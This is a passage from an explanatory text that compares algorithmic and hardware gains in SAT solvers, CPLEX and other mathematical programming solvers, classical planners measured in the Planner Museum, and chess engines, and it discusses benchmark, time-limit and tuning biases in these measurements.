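The table contradicts two prominent researchers' claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Progress was uneven. The jump in 2005 came from preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search starts. Biere and colleagues attribute a later jump, between about 2016 and 2020, to several techniques in combination, including local search, in which the solver starts from a complete assignment and repairs it.

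Every solver in the museum ran on a recent machine, so the results cannot show how much smaller the gain from newer solvers would have been on an old machine. In the time leap challenge, newer solvers solved 102 more problems than older ones on the new machine, but only 33 more on the old machine.

Biere and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, because all of them enter or organise the competitions whose success the museum documents. Developers also tune new solvers on past competition problems, which is probably why the choice of problem set affects how recent the progress looks. Two thirds of the gain between Chaff and the 2022 solver had arrived by 2005 when measured on the 2002 problems, compared with 43% when measured on the 2022 problems.

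The choice of problems can even reverse the ranking of recent solvers. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solves 15 fewer of the 2022 problems than the 2022 version of Kissat, but 24 more of the 2023 problems. Entrants supply many of the problems, and Biere and colleagues wondered whether some had picked ones that suited their own techniques. Differences of that size may therefore mean little, but the gap between the 2001 and 2022 solvers is far too large for the choice of problems to explain.

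Neither study reports planning problems separately. Progress on standard competition problems also does not carry over to every use of a solver. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared solvers on series of related problems, and on most families of optimisation problems the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than the much older MiniSat. A planner that repeatedly adds a step and tries again also gives its solver a series of related problems. A later chapter describes a similar museum for planners.

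### The 43-million-fold speedup

Companies more often plan with linear and integer programming. A *linear program* minimises or maximises a sum, such as total cost, while keeping other sums within limits, such as the hours available on each production line. An *integer program* also requires some variables to be whole numbers, so it can express yes-or-no decisions. The clause "*a* is true or *b* is false" becomes *a* + (1 − *b*) ≥ 1, with *a* and *b* restricted to 0 and 1, so an integer programming solver can be used on the van problem too.

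The best-known claim about algorithms and hardware in planning concerns a linear program for production planning. *Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report by the US president's scientific advisers whose general conclusion Sherry and Thompson tested, takes the example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. The model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. The report attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms, for a combined speedup of 43 million.

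The New York Times soon covered the point. *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (Lazowska, 2011) reproduced the newspaper's account, including Lazowska's remark that algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial".

The numbers match those in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017), a set of slides by Robert Bixby, who originally developed the commercial solver CPLEX. The slides describe a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On a 2 GHz Pentium 4, a processor of the early 2000s, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

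The algorithmic factor is about 43,500, which is 29.8 days divided by 59.1 seconds. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 81.6 years, so the 82 years were almost certainly calculated from the time measured on the Pentium 4, assuming that a computer from 1988 would have been 1,000 times slower.

| | 1988 machine | 2 GHz Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **CPLEX 1.0 (1988)** | 82 years (calculated) | 29.8 days (measured) |
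| **CPLEX 9.0 (2003)** | 16 hours (if the same factor applies) | 59.1 seconds (measured) |

Only the right-hand column contains measurements. They support the 43,000-fold algorithmic gain for this model on this machine. The 43-million-fold total is less certain because it assumes that newer hardware speeds up both programs equally. The calculation also ignores memory. Storing one eight-byte number for each variable takes 12.7 megabytes, more than most personal computers had in 1988, so the old machine would probably have failed long before the 82 years were up.

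The factor of 1,000 may also be too high. It implies that processors sped up by 58% a year for 15 years. Coyle and Hampton estimated 33% a year for the period before 2005, which would give a factor of about 72 and reduce the 82 years to about six. The steeper trend in the SPEC results from 1996 to 2004 would give a factor of about 500 and reduce the 82 years to 42. Personal computers may have improved faster than the servers in these tests, but a round number like 1,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

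The production-planning model is also an unusually favourable example for algorithms, which account for 61% of its improvement on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study by Bixby estimated that machines and algorithms each contributed three orders of magnitude to the improvement in linear programming between 1987 and 2001, or half the total on the same scale.

Gurobi (2015), a solver company that Bixby co-founded, noted on its version of the slide that the algorithm was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, improving the total each time, until no neighbouring corner is better. If all three versions used it, the whole 43,000-fold gain came from better implementations of the same basic method, for example by choosing the next corner more cleverly and skipping arithmetic with zeros. Sherry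 and Thompson's survey would leave out nearly all of this gain.

Such gains can come very unevenly. Bixby (2009), in *Real Time Applications*, reports on linear programs from a system that plans the next day's operations. The 1988 version of CPLEX took more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. The times evidently come from a single machine, since ten years of hardware progress alone would have given far more than the 1.5-fold speedup between 1994 and 2004. The earlier speedup, of at least 133-fold, coincided with a switch to the dual simplex method, a variant that approaches the best solution from outside the permitted region. A forecast made in 1994 by extending the previous six years would have greatly overestimated the next decade's gains.

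### Integer programs

Integer programs are harder because the solution at the best corner may include a fraction, such as half a truck. Most solvers handle this with *branch and bound*. They first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the resulting linear program. If a variable comes out as 3.5, they split the problem in two, with the variable at most 3 in one part and at least 4 in the other, and repeat the process on each part. They drop any part that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. The parts form a search tree, and most of the progress in integer programming has come from making this tree smaller.

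A supply-chain model in Bixby's 2017 slides covered a week of production, inventory and truck shipments for one factory. At first the solver could not find good plans for it, so the modellers fixed some of the decisions with a rule of thumb based on how the company's schedulers worked, and let the solver handle the rest. On this reduced problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX searched 489,870 nodes of the tree and the 2007 version searched 12 to reach the same best value. Node counts do not depend on the speed of the machine, so this is an algorithmic gain. Later solvers could handle the original model in about 100 seconds, with plans that were 20% better.

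Better algorithms can also make it possible to meet a planning deadline. The dispatching system in Bixby's 2009 slides had to make decisions in 15 seconds, or 30 at most. The 1997 version of CPLEX found no usable plan for any test case in 15 seconds, and found one for only 20% of them in 30 seconds. The 2003 version found plans that were provably within about 10% of the best possible in 15 seconds, and within 1.5% in 30 seconds. Power-grid operators also use integer programs to schedule power stations, and a later chapter covers the savings.

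The 2010 report to the president cited an algorithmic speedup of about 30,000 times for integer programming between 1991 and 2008. This matches Bixby's figure of 29,530, which is the product of the speedups from each version of CPLEX to the next. Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found a speedup of only 67.9 times, apparently on the same library of real-world problems and with the same time limit of 30,000 seconds.

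The time limit probably explains most of the difference. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit, and if the others count as 30,000 seconds each, a direct comparison leaves out any extra time they would have needed. Neighbouring versions usually time out on similar problems, so the chain of speedups misses less of the improvement. But it combines gains on different groups of problems, so no single problem may have become 29,530 times faster to solve. The true average is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

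Bixby extended the chain with improvements to Gurobi's solver and estimated a 1.3-million-fold speedup between 1991 and about 2017. By this estimate, a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a current machine. The implied hardware speedup is about 4,300-fold, which would put hardware's share of the combined speedup at 37% on a logarithmic scale. Like the 82-year figure, this comparison is a calculation that assumes the solver and hardware speedups don't interact.

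### Twenty years of progress, measured more carefully

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) tried to measure hardware and algorithms separately in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. To isolate the effect of hardware, they used a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed in twenty years. Its 2000 and 2019 versions took exactly the same number of steps on every problem. According to their slides on the study, the old version took 1,146 seconds on average on a Pentium III and 55.6 seconds on a recent Intel i7. The new version took 55.8 seconds on the i7, so the code had not become faster, and the gain of about 20-fold came from hardware.

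That factor is close to the 23 or so that Coyle and Hampton's estimated growth rates would give between 2001 and 2020. However, it applies only to an otherwise idle processor. When other programs kept the remaining cores busy, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the gain fell to 9.5-fold, because the cores share memory and a power budget. A company that runs many planning jobs on one machine gets a hardware gain closer to 9.5-fold for each job, though it completes more jobs at once.

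To measure progress from algorithms, the researchers ran old and new solvers on the i7. For each problem, they compared the fastest of up to three old solvers with the fastest of up to five new ones. The new solvers could use up to eight cores.

| | Hardware | Algorithms | Total | Hardware's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear programs** | 20-fold | 9-fold | 180-fold | 58% |
| **Integer programs** | 20-fold | 50-fold | 1,000-fold | 43% |

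On a busy machine, the shares would fall to 51% and 37%. Over twenty years, hardware improved by 16% a year, linear programming algorithms by 12% and integer programming algorithms by 22%. Counting parallel runs as algorithmic progress is debatable, since the extra cores are hardware, but an old single-core program could not have used them.

The averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day, which excludes most of the integer programs. Of the 240 problems in the standard benchmark set from 2017, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours, even on the modern machine, so the 50-fold average doesn't apply to them. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these 149 problems and finished 123 of them in under ten minutes.

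Faster hardware would have helped them little. Only 14 of the test problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have solved just 14 more within a two-hour limit. The theory of exponential search predicts a similar result, because multiplying a computer's speed lets it search only slightly deeper. Koch and colleagues observe that a better algorithm is usually what first makes a problem solvable, after which both algorithms and hardware reduce the solving time, until the problem is easy and only hardware reduces it further.

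Memory is an exception, because it can determine whether a problem is solvable at all. A linear program with 29 million variables, published in 2008, needed about 256 gigabytes, far more than most researchers had. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days, with the program moving data between memory and disk. A modern solver on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory takes 16.5 hours. No one has worked out how much of this 200-fold speedup came from algorithms, faster processors, memory and money.

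Koch and colleagues did not fill the fourth cell, because the new programs do not run on the old 32-bit machine. But they report one reason to expect a negative interaction. Recent hardware mostly adds cores, which help by processing many nodes of the search tree at once, while better algorithms leave fewer nodes to process. Of 339 integer programs, the old solvers finished two without branching and the new ones finished 25. Without branching, there is no tree to divide among the cores. They conclude that hardware and algorithms now reinforce each other less than they used to.

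### How the choice of tests changes the speedup

The time limit can change the measured speedup by more than a factor of 200. If a solver fails to finish, the researcher has to give it a score, commonly the time limit or, as a penalty, a multiple of it. Koch and colleagues calculated the average speedup on the 2017 benchmark set under six such rules, using the same solvers and machine each time.

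| Time limit | Unsolved counts as the limit | Unsolved counts as 10 times the limit | Unsolved counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The same experiment can produce almost any headline figure, so Koch and colleagues report two separate results: a 50-fold speedup on problems that both generations of solvers can solve, and the number of problems that only the new solvers can solve. Reporting both is less convenient than giving one number, but it makes progress much harder to exaggerate.

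The choice of problems has a similar effect. Leaving out easy problems raises the average speedup, because those that were already solved quickly rarely got much faster. In an earlier study of 758 integer programs, the 2002 version of CPLEX was 12 times as fast as the 1997 version overall, but 528 times as fast on the programs that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

Selecting problems by the old solver's running time also biases the comparison. Reordering a problem's constraints changes nothing mathematically, but it can make a solver much faster or slower. Some of the problems that took the old version 27 hours therefore did so because of bad luck, and almost any other solver would have looked better on them. When Koch and colleagues shuffled each problem ten times, the size of the search tree varied about twice as much for the old solvers as for the new ones on a single core.

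Benchmark collections lean towards difficult problems because people seldom submit one that a solver handled at the first attempt. This bias probably exaggerates progress. The collections also lack models that nobody wrote down because no solver of the time could have solved them, which hides some progress.

Developers then tune their solvers on these same collections, which favours the newer programs. Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this overfitting "the elephant in the room" in *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*. They cite a study in which researchers brought an old version of CPLEX to top performance by tuning its settings on public benchmarks. Part of the apparent improvement in algorithms over twenty years may therefore come from better default settings. Users who keep the defaults still benefit, but only to the extent that their problems resemble the benchmarks.

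The choice of solver can matter as much as its age. In the 2017 benchmark tests, more problems could be solved in two seconds with the best solver for each problem than in four hours with the worst. Koch and colleagues compared the best available solvers of each period, which avoids counting one company's catching up with another as progress. But nobody knows in advance which solver will be best, so an actual user in either period would have done worse.

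### Solvers built for graphics processors

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear or integer programming solver that used graphics processors. The simplex method works in sequence, and each step uses large tables that are almost entirely zeros. The main alternative, the interior-point method, goes through the middle of the permitted region instead of along its edge. It takes fewer steps but has to solve a large system of equations at each one. Neither method's work divides easily among the thousands of simple arithmetic units in a graphics processor.

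Researchers have since made progress by starting from the hardware and looking for an algorithm to suit it. Their choice was the *primal-dual hybrid gradient* method, the basis of PDLP, a solver that Google researchers introduced in 2021. Suppose a factory wants to minimise its total cost *c*ᵀ*x*, where *x* lists the quantities to produce and *c* their unit costs. It must meet the requirements *Ax* = *b*, and no quantity can be negative. The method keeps a current guess for the quantities and another for *y*, a list of prices for the requirements. It then repeats two updates with small step sizes *s* and *t*:

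*x*′ = max(0, *x* − *s*(*c* − *A*ᵀ*y*))

*y*′ = *y* + *t*(*b* − *A*(2*x*′ − *x*))

The first update increases a quantity if it is worth more at current prices than it costs, and otherwise reduces it. The second raises the price of any requirement the plan does not yet meet. Using 2*x*′ − *x* instead of *x*′ goes slightly further in the direction of the latest change, which keeps the two guesses from cycling forever.

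The method may need many rounds, but each does little more than multiply the table *A* by a list of numbers, and the solver never has to solve a system of equations. The entries in the result are separate sums, so thousands of arithmetic units can compute them at once. Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang wrote cuPDLP, a version for graphics processors that also restarts the method at intervals to speed it up.

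In their survey, Huang and colleagues report that cuPDLP-C, a later version written in C, improved speed by another 50% and has clear advantages over simplex and interior-point solvers on extremely large linear programs. A newer variant, r²HPDHG, can also beat traditional solvers in some settings. Huang and colleagues make no such general claim about problems of ordinary size.

The new solvers are usually less accurate. According to the survey, they typically stop at a tolerance of about one part in 10,000. An error of that size is often acceptable in a production plan, but solving to a much stricter tolerance is a different task, much as finding the shortest plan is a different task from finding any plan. cuPDLP-C has nevertheless reached the top of a public ranking of linear programming solvers. It ran on a professional graphics card, while the conventional solvers ran on an ordinary desktop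 processor that costs far less, so some of its advantage comes from spending more on hardware.

Dividing the speedup of such a solver between hardware and algorithm would make little sense, because most of the gain comes from their interaction. An old simplex program cannot run on a graphics processor without a rewrite, so its cell in the table is empty. The new method can run on a conventional processor, but without the parallelism for which the researchers chose it.

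Integer programs have benefited much less from graphics processors, because every node of a search tree may need a different calculation. In 2023, Gurobi gave this as one of its reasons for not using them. Another was that they work poorly on tables that are mostly zeros. Huang and colleagues still considered graphics processors a poor fit for integer programming in 2026, and found that most mainstream commercial solvers had not adopted them.

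## Planners from 1998 to 2023 compared on one machine

Classical planners have competed in public since the first International Planning Competition in 1998. Before that, researchers could seldom compare planners directly, because the programs read problems in different formats. For the competition, Drew McDermott and the organising committee defined the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem consists of a *domain*, which describes the possible actions, such as loading a parcel, and an *instance*, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Five planners entered in 1998 and 16 in 2000 (Howe and Dahlman, 2002, *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning*). In 2023, the classical tracks alone had 34 (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*).

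The published competition results do not show how much better the 2023 winner is than the 2000 winner, because the problems, machines and scoring rules kept changing. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) applied the SAT Museum's approach to planners. They took up to three of the best-ranked planners from each track that did not require optimal plans, repaired the old code and ran 29 planners on the same type of processor. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per instance.

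The test problems come from 42 domains that the competitions introduced between 1998 and 2018. Many original instances are too easy for modern planners, so Lequen and colleagues used larger ones from a collection called Autoscale. There are 30 instances per domain, or 1,260 in total. The table lists the best planner released by each competition year.

| Year | Best planner so far | Instances solved | Main method |
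|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 | Translation into satisfiability |
| 2000 | Fast Forward | 537 | Delete-relaxation heuristic |
| 2002, 2004, 2006 | Fast Forward | 537 | |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 | Landmarks added to Fast Forward's heuristic |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 | Improved sequence of searches |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 | Partial delete relaxation |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 | Portfolio |
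| 2023 | Levitron | 953 | Portfolio |

### Fast Forward's heuristic

Fast Forward estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. In this *delete relaxation*, a van that drives from the depot to the clinic counts as being in both places afterwards. Facts only accumulate, so a planner can quickly find some plan for the easier problem. Fast Forward uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate, or heuristic value.

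When the van has one parcel for the clinic and one for the school, the relaxed plan from the start has six actions: load both parcels, drive to the clinic and to the school, and unload each parcel. Counting only loadings and unloadings, as in the first chapter, gave 4. If the van loads a parcel first, the estimate falls to 5. If it drives to the clinic empty, the estimate stays at 6. In the relaxed plan, the van then has to return to the depot, load both parcels and drive to the school, but it can still unload at the clinic without going back there. The true distance from there is 7, so the estimate is too low, but it correctly ranks loading a parcel above driving off empty.

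Mercury reduces this kind of error by applying the relaxation to only some of the facts. If only the parcels follow the relaxed rules and the van can still be in just one place at a time, the estimate for the empty van at the clinic becomes 7, which is correct.

A 1998 planner called HSP ignored deletions before Fast Forward did, but it estimated the actions needed for each goal separately and added them up. With 20 parcels for the clinic, it would count the same drive 20 times and estimate 60 actions, where Fast Forward's method gives the correct 41. HSP solved 37 of the museum's instances, and its successor from 2000 solved 299. The details of the heuristic and the search evidently mattered a great deal, although the museum does not separate their effects.

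### Landmarks, novelty and portfolios

A *landmark* is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan. For instance, each parcel has to be in the van at some point, and the van has to visit the clinic. LAMA steers its search towards states that have already achieved many landmarks (Richter and Westphal, 2010, *The LAMA Planner*). A plain count of landmarks would rate driving to the clinic empty as highly as loading a parcel, because each achieves one. Fast Forward's heuristic distinguishes between the two.

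LAMA uses both heuristics. It keeps four queues of states to explore, two for each heuristic, and takes the most promising state from each queue in turn. One queue in each pair contains only states reached by *preferred* actions, which look useful based on the planner's analysis of the relaxed problem. If one heuristic is misleading on a problem, the search can still make progress with the other.

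Planners can also look for states that differ from those already seen. The *novelty* of a state is the size of the smallest combination of facts that appears in it for the first time. With 20 parcels, the van problem has 3.3 trillion states but only 3,280 possible pairs of facts. A search that keeps a state only if it contains a new pair therefore keeps at most 3,280 states.

Pruning states that aren't novel can discard every route to the goal. According to *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), checking for new single facts or pairs of facts is enough to solve most problems with one goal, so a planner can often work through several goals one at a time. *Best-first width search* avoids discarding routes by exploring novel states first and using heuristics to choose among them.

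Combining good methods does not always help. Corrêa and Seipp (2024), in *Consolidating LAMA with Best-First Width Search*, tested planners on 2,426 competition tasks with five minutes for each. LAMA solved 2,081, but only 2,029 after they added a queue from the strongest version of best-first width search. They then removed parts of both planners until they arrived at NOLAN, which solved 2,120. NOLAN still did badly on tasks with very many facts. In one such domain, where LAMA solved all 20 tasks, NOLAN solved four and often ran out of memory.

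*Portfolios*, such as Saarplan and Levitron, combine whole planners, usually by giving each a share of the time. Levitron adds a planner that works directly with general action descriptions, without first listing every concrete action, which helps when that list would be very long. In 2023, teams described 25 of their 65 classical entries as portfolios. Critics object that a portfolio can win mainly because of a component someone else wrote, and that its success is harder to learn from. Taitler and colleagues allowed them anyway, partly because the boundary is unclear. LAMA, for example, also runs several searches, but few people call it a portfolio.

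### How steady the progress was

Each competition after 2008 produced a new record, which rose by about 46 instances a year between 2008 and 2011, 13 a year to 2014, 27 a year to 2018 and 5 a year to 2023. Lequen and colleagues describe this progress as steady, though the rate varied widely. More than half of the rise since 1998 came by 2000.

BlackBox's score of 42 is a poor measure of how useful it was in 1998, because the instances were sized to challenge modern planners. BlackBox also searches for a plan with the fewest time steps, which is harder than finding any plan. But HSP had no such requirement and did no better, so the extra difficulty cannot fully explain BlackBox's low score.

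The flat period from 2000 to 2008 may partly reflect which planners the museum could include. Only five planners represent the competitions of 2002, 2004 and 2006. SGPlan, which won in 2006, is missing because its 2008 entry relied on knowledge of specific test domains. The competitions also shifted their emphasis to problems with time and numbers in 2002 and to plan quality in 2006, neither of which is measured in the museum.

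Some low scores may have technical causes. Fast Downward, the 2004 winner, solved none of the instances from the 2018 domains, while the first version of LAMA, which builds on Fast Downward, solved 79. A problem with the input or the old code could explain this. The flat years do not depend on those zeros, however, because even without the 2018 domains, Fast Forward solved 484 instances and the better of the two Fast Downward versions solved 458.

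LAMA's performance in 2023 raises more doubt about recent progress. The organisers ran it as a baseline on seven new domains, and *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) gives the scores. In the track that rewarded short or low-cost plans, LAMA scored 68.76 and the winner 71.86, or 4.5% more. In the *agile* track, which rewarded speed, LAMA scored 40.28 and the official winner, DecStar, 40.25. Developers had kept improving LAMA's code but had not changed its core method.

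In the museum, by contrast, Levitron solves 22% more instances than the 2011 version of LAMA. The competition and the museum measure different things, and developers might also have tuned recent planners to the museum's familiar domains. Howe and Dahlman found evidence of such tuning in an earlier generation, in which eight of nine planners did significantly better on the problems their developers had used.

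Tuning to known domains probably does not explain the gains up to 2018. No planner up to that year could have been tuned in advance on the 2018 domains, yet the later planners still solve more instances from them. In the museum's results, Fast Forward solves 53, the two versions of LAMA 79 and 90, Mercury 99 and Saarplan 108. Saarplan solves 20% more instances than the 2011 version of LAMA on these domains and 19% more overall. These results cannot show whether tuning helped Levitron, because its developers knew the 2018 domains.

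Newer planners are also not better in every domain. On Scanalyzer, a domain from 2008, almost no planner solves more than 20 instances, but System R from 2000 solves all 30. On Satellite, SimPlanner from 2002 solves about twice as many instances as recent planners. System R has the highest score, alone or tied, in eight of the 42 domains, compared with 17 for Saarplan and 14 for the newer Levitron. These results support Taitler and colleagues' warning against treating a competition's winners as the state of the art and the other entries as obsolete.

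The choice of domains can easily change how planners with similar scores rank. Howe and Dahlman made ten random draws of 30 domains from their collection and ranked 13 planner versions on each. For only 56% of pairs, the same planner came out ahead in all ten draws. Levitron's lead of 27 instances over Saarplan is therefore weak evidence of progress since 2018, but its lead of 416 over Fast Forward is strong evidence of progress since 2000.

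Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the museum paper, also co-wrote Levitron and helped to create the Autoscale collection, so he is not neutral. The code, instances and results are public, so others can test different choices.

### The same planner on a faster machine

The museum has no old machine, so it cannot measure the gain from hardware or any interaction between hardware and algorithms. Its limits also differ from those developers built their planners for. The planning competition allowed 6 GB of memory in 2011 (García-Olaya, Jiménez and Linares López, 2011) and 8 GiB in 2023. The museum's 4 GiB may therefore hold back some recent planners, but it is far more than many computers had around 2000.

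Howe and Dahlman ran 13 versions of seven planners on 504 problems, using two computers, one with a 170 MHz processor and 128 MB of memory and the other with 440 MHz and 256 MB. The total number of problems solved, summed across all versions, rose from 2,632 on the slower machine to 2,686 on the faster one, an increase of 2%. The change for individual versions ranged from one problem fewer to 13 more.

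Most planners either solved a problem quickly or did not solve it at all. On the faster machine, the median time for a solved problem was between 0.1 and 4.3 seconds, depending on the planner, although the time limit was 30 minutes. Allowing more than 15 minutes made little difference. On the slower machine, 2,987 of the 3,920 unsuccessful runs ended before the time limit, so a faster processor alone would probably not have made them succeed.

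Small changes in the wording of a problem had a larger effect. Howe and Dahlman shuffled the order of actions and preconditions, which does not change the problem. The most sensitive planner then solved some versions but not others for 41% of the problems, and the least sensitive did so for 3%. They also accepted the planners' own reports of success, and some of the plans were wrong. A 2% hardware gain is small compared with these sources of error. Both machines were also weak by the standards of the time, when some competitors asked for 1 GB of memory.

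Corrêa and Seipp's results allow an estimate for modern planners, because the agile score contains information about solving times. A task solved in *t* seconds earns

1 − log *t* / log 300,

with full marks for one second or less and none after 300 seconds. On a logarithmic time axis from 1 to 300 seconds, this is the fraction of the axis that remains when the planner finishes. The total score therefore equals the average number of tasks solved across that axis.

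LAMA scored 1,737 and had solved 2,081 tasks by the end. If the number of solved tasks grew evenly along the axis, it must have been about 1,394 after one second to average 1,737. It would then have grown by 687 over a 300-fold increase in time, or by about 280 for each tenfold increase, which is 11% of all the tasks in the test and 13% of those LAMA solved. A machine ten times as fast would have the same effect as ten times as much time, provided that memory does not run out.

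The gain is probably smaller near the time limit, where the easier tasks are already solved. NOLAN solved more tasks in 100 seconds than any of seven leading competition planners did in 300, and the best of those solved 2,050. Tripling NOLAN's time from 100 to 300 seconds therefore added at most 69 tasks. If each further tripling added the same number, a tenfold speedup would add no more than about 145 tasks, or 7% of NOLAN's total.

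Portfolios may benefit more from extra time, because some of their components start only after others have stopped. For the portfolio Fast Downward Stone Soup 2023, the same calculation as for LAMA gives about 480 tasks per tenfold increase, although the assumption of even growth is less plausible there. Portfolios work well because individual planners gain little from extra time. If a planner loses only a small share of its solutions when its time is cut to a tenth, ten planners with different strengths can share the half hour and solve more tasks than any one of them would alone.

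### Memory as a limit

*GONDOR to the Rescue* (Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman, 2026) measured how memory affects *greedy best-first search*, which always continues from the state with the lowest heuristic value. The study tested ten heuristics on each of 400 planning problems with numeric quantities, with ten minutes per run. Even with 8 GB, the search often ran out of memory after 30 to 200 seconds.

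When memory runs low, their new program keeps a random sample of about one state in 100, discards the rest, and continues searching. Once it reaches the goal, it searches again between the states it kept to reconstruct the full plan. It also compresses its record of visited states, so it occasionally treats a new state as one already visited. Vernik and colleagues tested both programs with both amounts of memory, an unusually complete comparison.

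| | 512 MB | 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy search** | 2,000 runs solved | 2,339 |
| **GONDOR with compressed record** | 2,196 | 2,406 |

Giving the old program 16 times as much memory adds 339 solved runs, and replacing it with the new program without adding memory adds 196. Making both changes adds 406, which is 129 fewer than the sum of the separate gains. The gains partly overlap because a program that manages its memory well benefits less from having more.

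### A rough value for the missing cell

These studies suggest a range for what Fast Forward would have solved on a machine from 2000. At Coyle and Hampton's growth rates, single-task speed rose about 40-fold between 2000 and 2023, or 1.6 tenfold increases. Howe and Dahlman's 2% gain from a processor with 2.6 times the clock speed corresponds to about 5% per tenfold increase, or 27 more museum instances for Fast Forward. LAMA's estimated gain of 11% of all tasks would correspond to 144 instances.

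On those assumptions, Fast Forward would have solved between about 310 and 490 instances on the older machine, compared with 537 on the museum's. Faster processors would then account for between 9% and 36% of the improvement from Fast Forward in 2000 to Levitron in 2023, if the gain from hardware is counted before the gain from algorithms. The corresponding figure in the time leap challenge for satisfiability solvers was 16%.

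The range is wide because no one has measured how Fast Forward's score on these instances changes with running time. The range also leaves out memory growth, which would increase hardware's share. It is even less certain how Levitron would perform on a machine from 2000, since it might not fit into memory. Crediting algorithms first could therefore give hardware a much larger share, as it did for satisfiability solvers.

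For a given planner today, a better search method can help more than a tenfold faster processor. In one of Corrêa and Seipp's tests, a planner with only a novelty-based queue solved 1,668 tasks. Adding a second queue, sorted by Fast Forward's heuristic and limited to states reached by preferred actions, raised that to 2,081 on the same machine with the same five-minute limit.

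## Chess engines with unequal computing power, and the historical record

Chess is well suited to comparing old and new programs, because they can play each other directly. Anyone can also simulate a slower machine by giving a program less time or fewer positions to search. Chess programmers report the results in *Elo* points, the rating scale for human players. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

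1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

Elo points from different sources are hard to compare. A measured gap depends on the opponents, the thinking time and the opening positions, according to the FAQ of Stockfish, an open-source program that has been among the world's strongest for over a decade. From balanced openings, the best programs now draw almost all their slower games against each other. In the FAQ's example, a convincing victory of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. Regan adds in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system at all.

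### What a doubling of speed is worth

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had the program Houdini 3 play a copy of itself that could search only half as many positions per move. The slower pairings played 5,000 games each and the fastest about 1,000. Seven of the twelve results are below.

| Positions per move | Elo gain from doubling | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% |
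| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 23% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 33% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% |
| 4 million to 8 million | 78 | 64% |

Each doubling of computing power lets the program search roughly the same distance deeper, so an extra step must be worth less the deeper the program already searches. Ken Thompson found the same pattern around 1980 with the chess machine Belle, for which each extra step was worth about 200 rating points at first but less beyond a depth of seven.

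Laskos's rule of thumb, fitted to the results, is that a doubling at *N* positions per move adds about 18,100 / (ln *N*)² points. The rule does not hold for every program. In Blass's *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Stockfish's gain per doubling first rises, from 40 points between 100 and 200 positions to 286 between 6,250 and 12,500. It then falls to about 28 near 100 million, though the last figure comes from only 100 games.

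Because the value of a doubling changes so much, Elo points do not convert into speed at a fixed rate. For Houdini, a 300-point algorithmic improvement equals one doubling of speed at 2,000 positions per move. At two million positions per move, by Laskos's rule, it equals about four doublings, or a factor of 16.

Extra cores help a chess engine less than a proportional increase in speed. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest conditions* (2023) reproduces a comparison from *Fishtest*, the Stockfish project's testing system. In very fast games, Stockfish gained 327 points from running on eight threads instead of one, but a single thread with eight times as much time per game beat the eight threads by 66 points. Eight times the time therefore added about 393 points, or 131 per doubling, so the eight threads played about as well as one thread running 5.6 times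 as fast.

The gains may eventually stop. Regan imagines that today's best programs could draw some share of their games against any opponent, even a perfect one. If that share were a tenth, no opponent could score more than 95% against them, which would cap ratings at about 510 points above their own.

### New programs on old machines

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second, according to Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022).

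In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) examined what hardware a modern chess program would have needed to reach Kasparov's rating of 2,850. "Hardware overhang" means that existing machines could support much stronger performance than current algorithms achieve on them. Hippke ran Stockfish 8, from 2016, in 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, then matched the slowed versions to old processors. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994.

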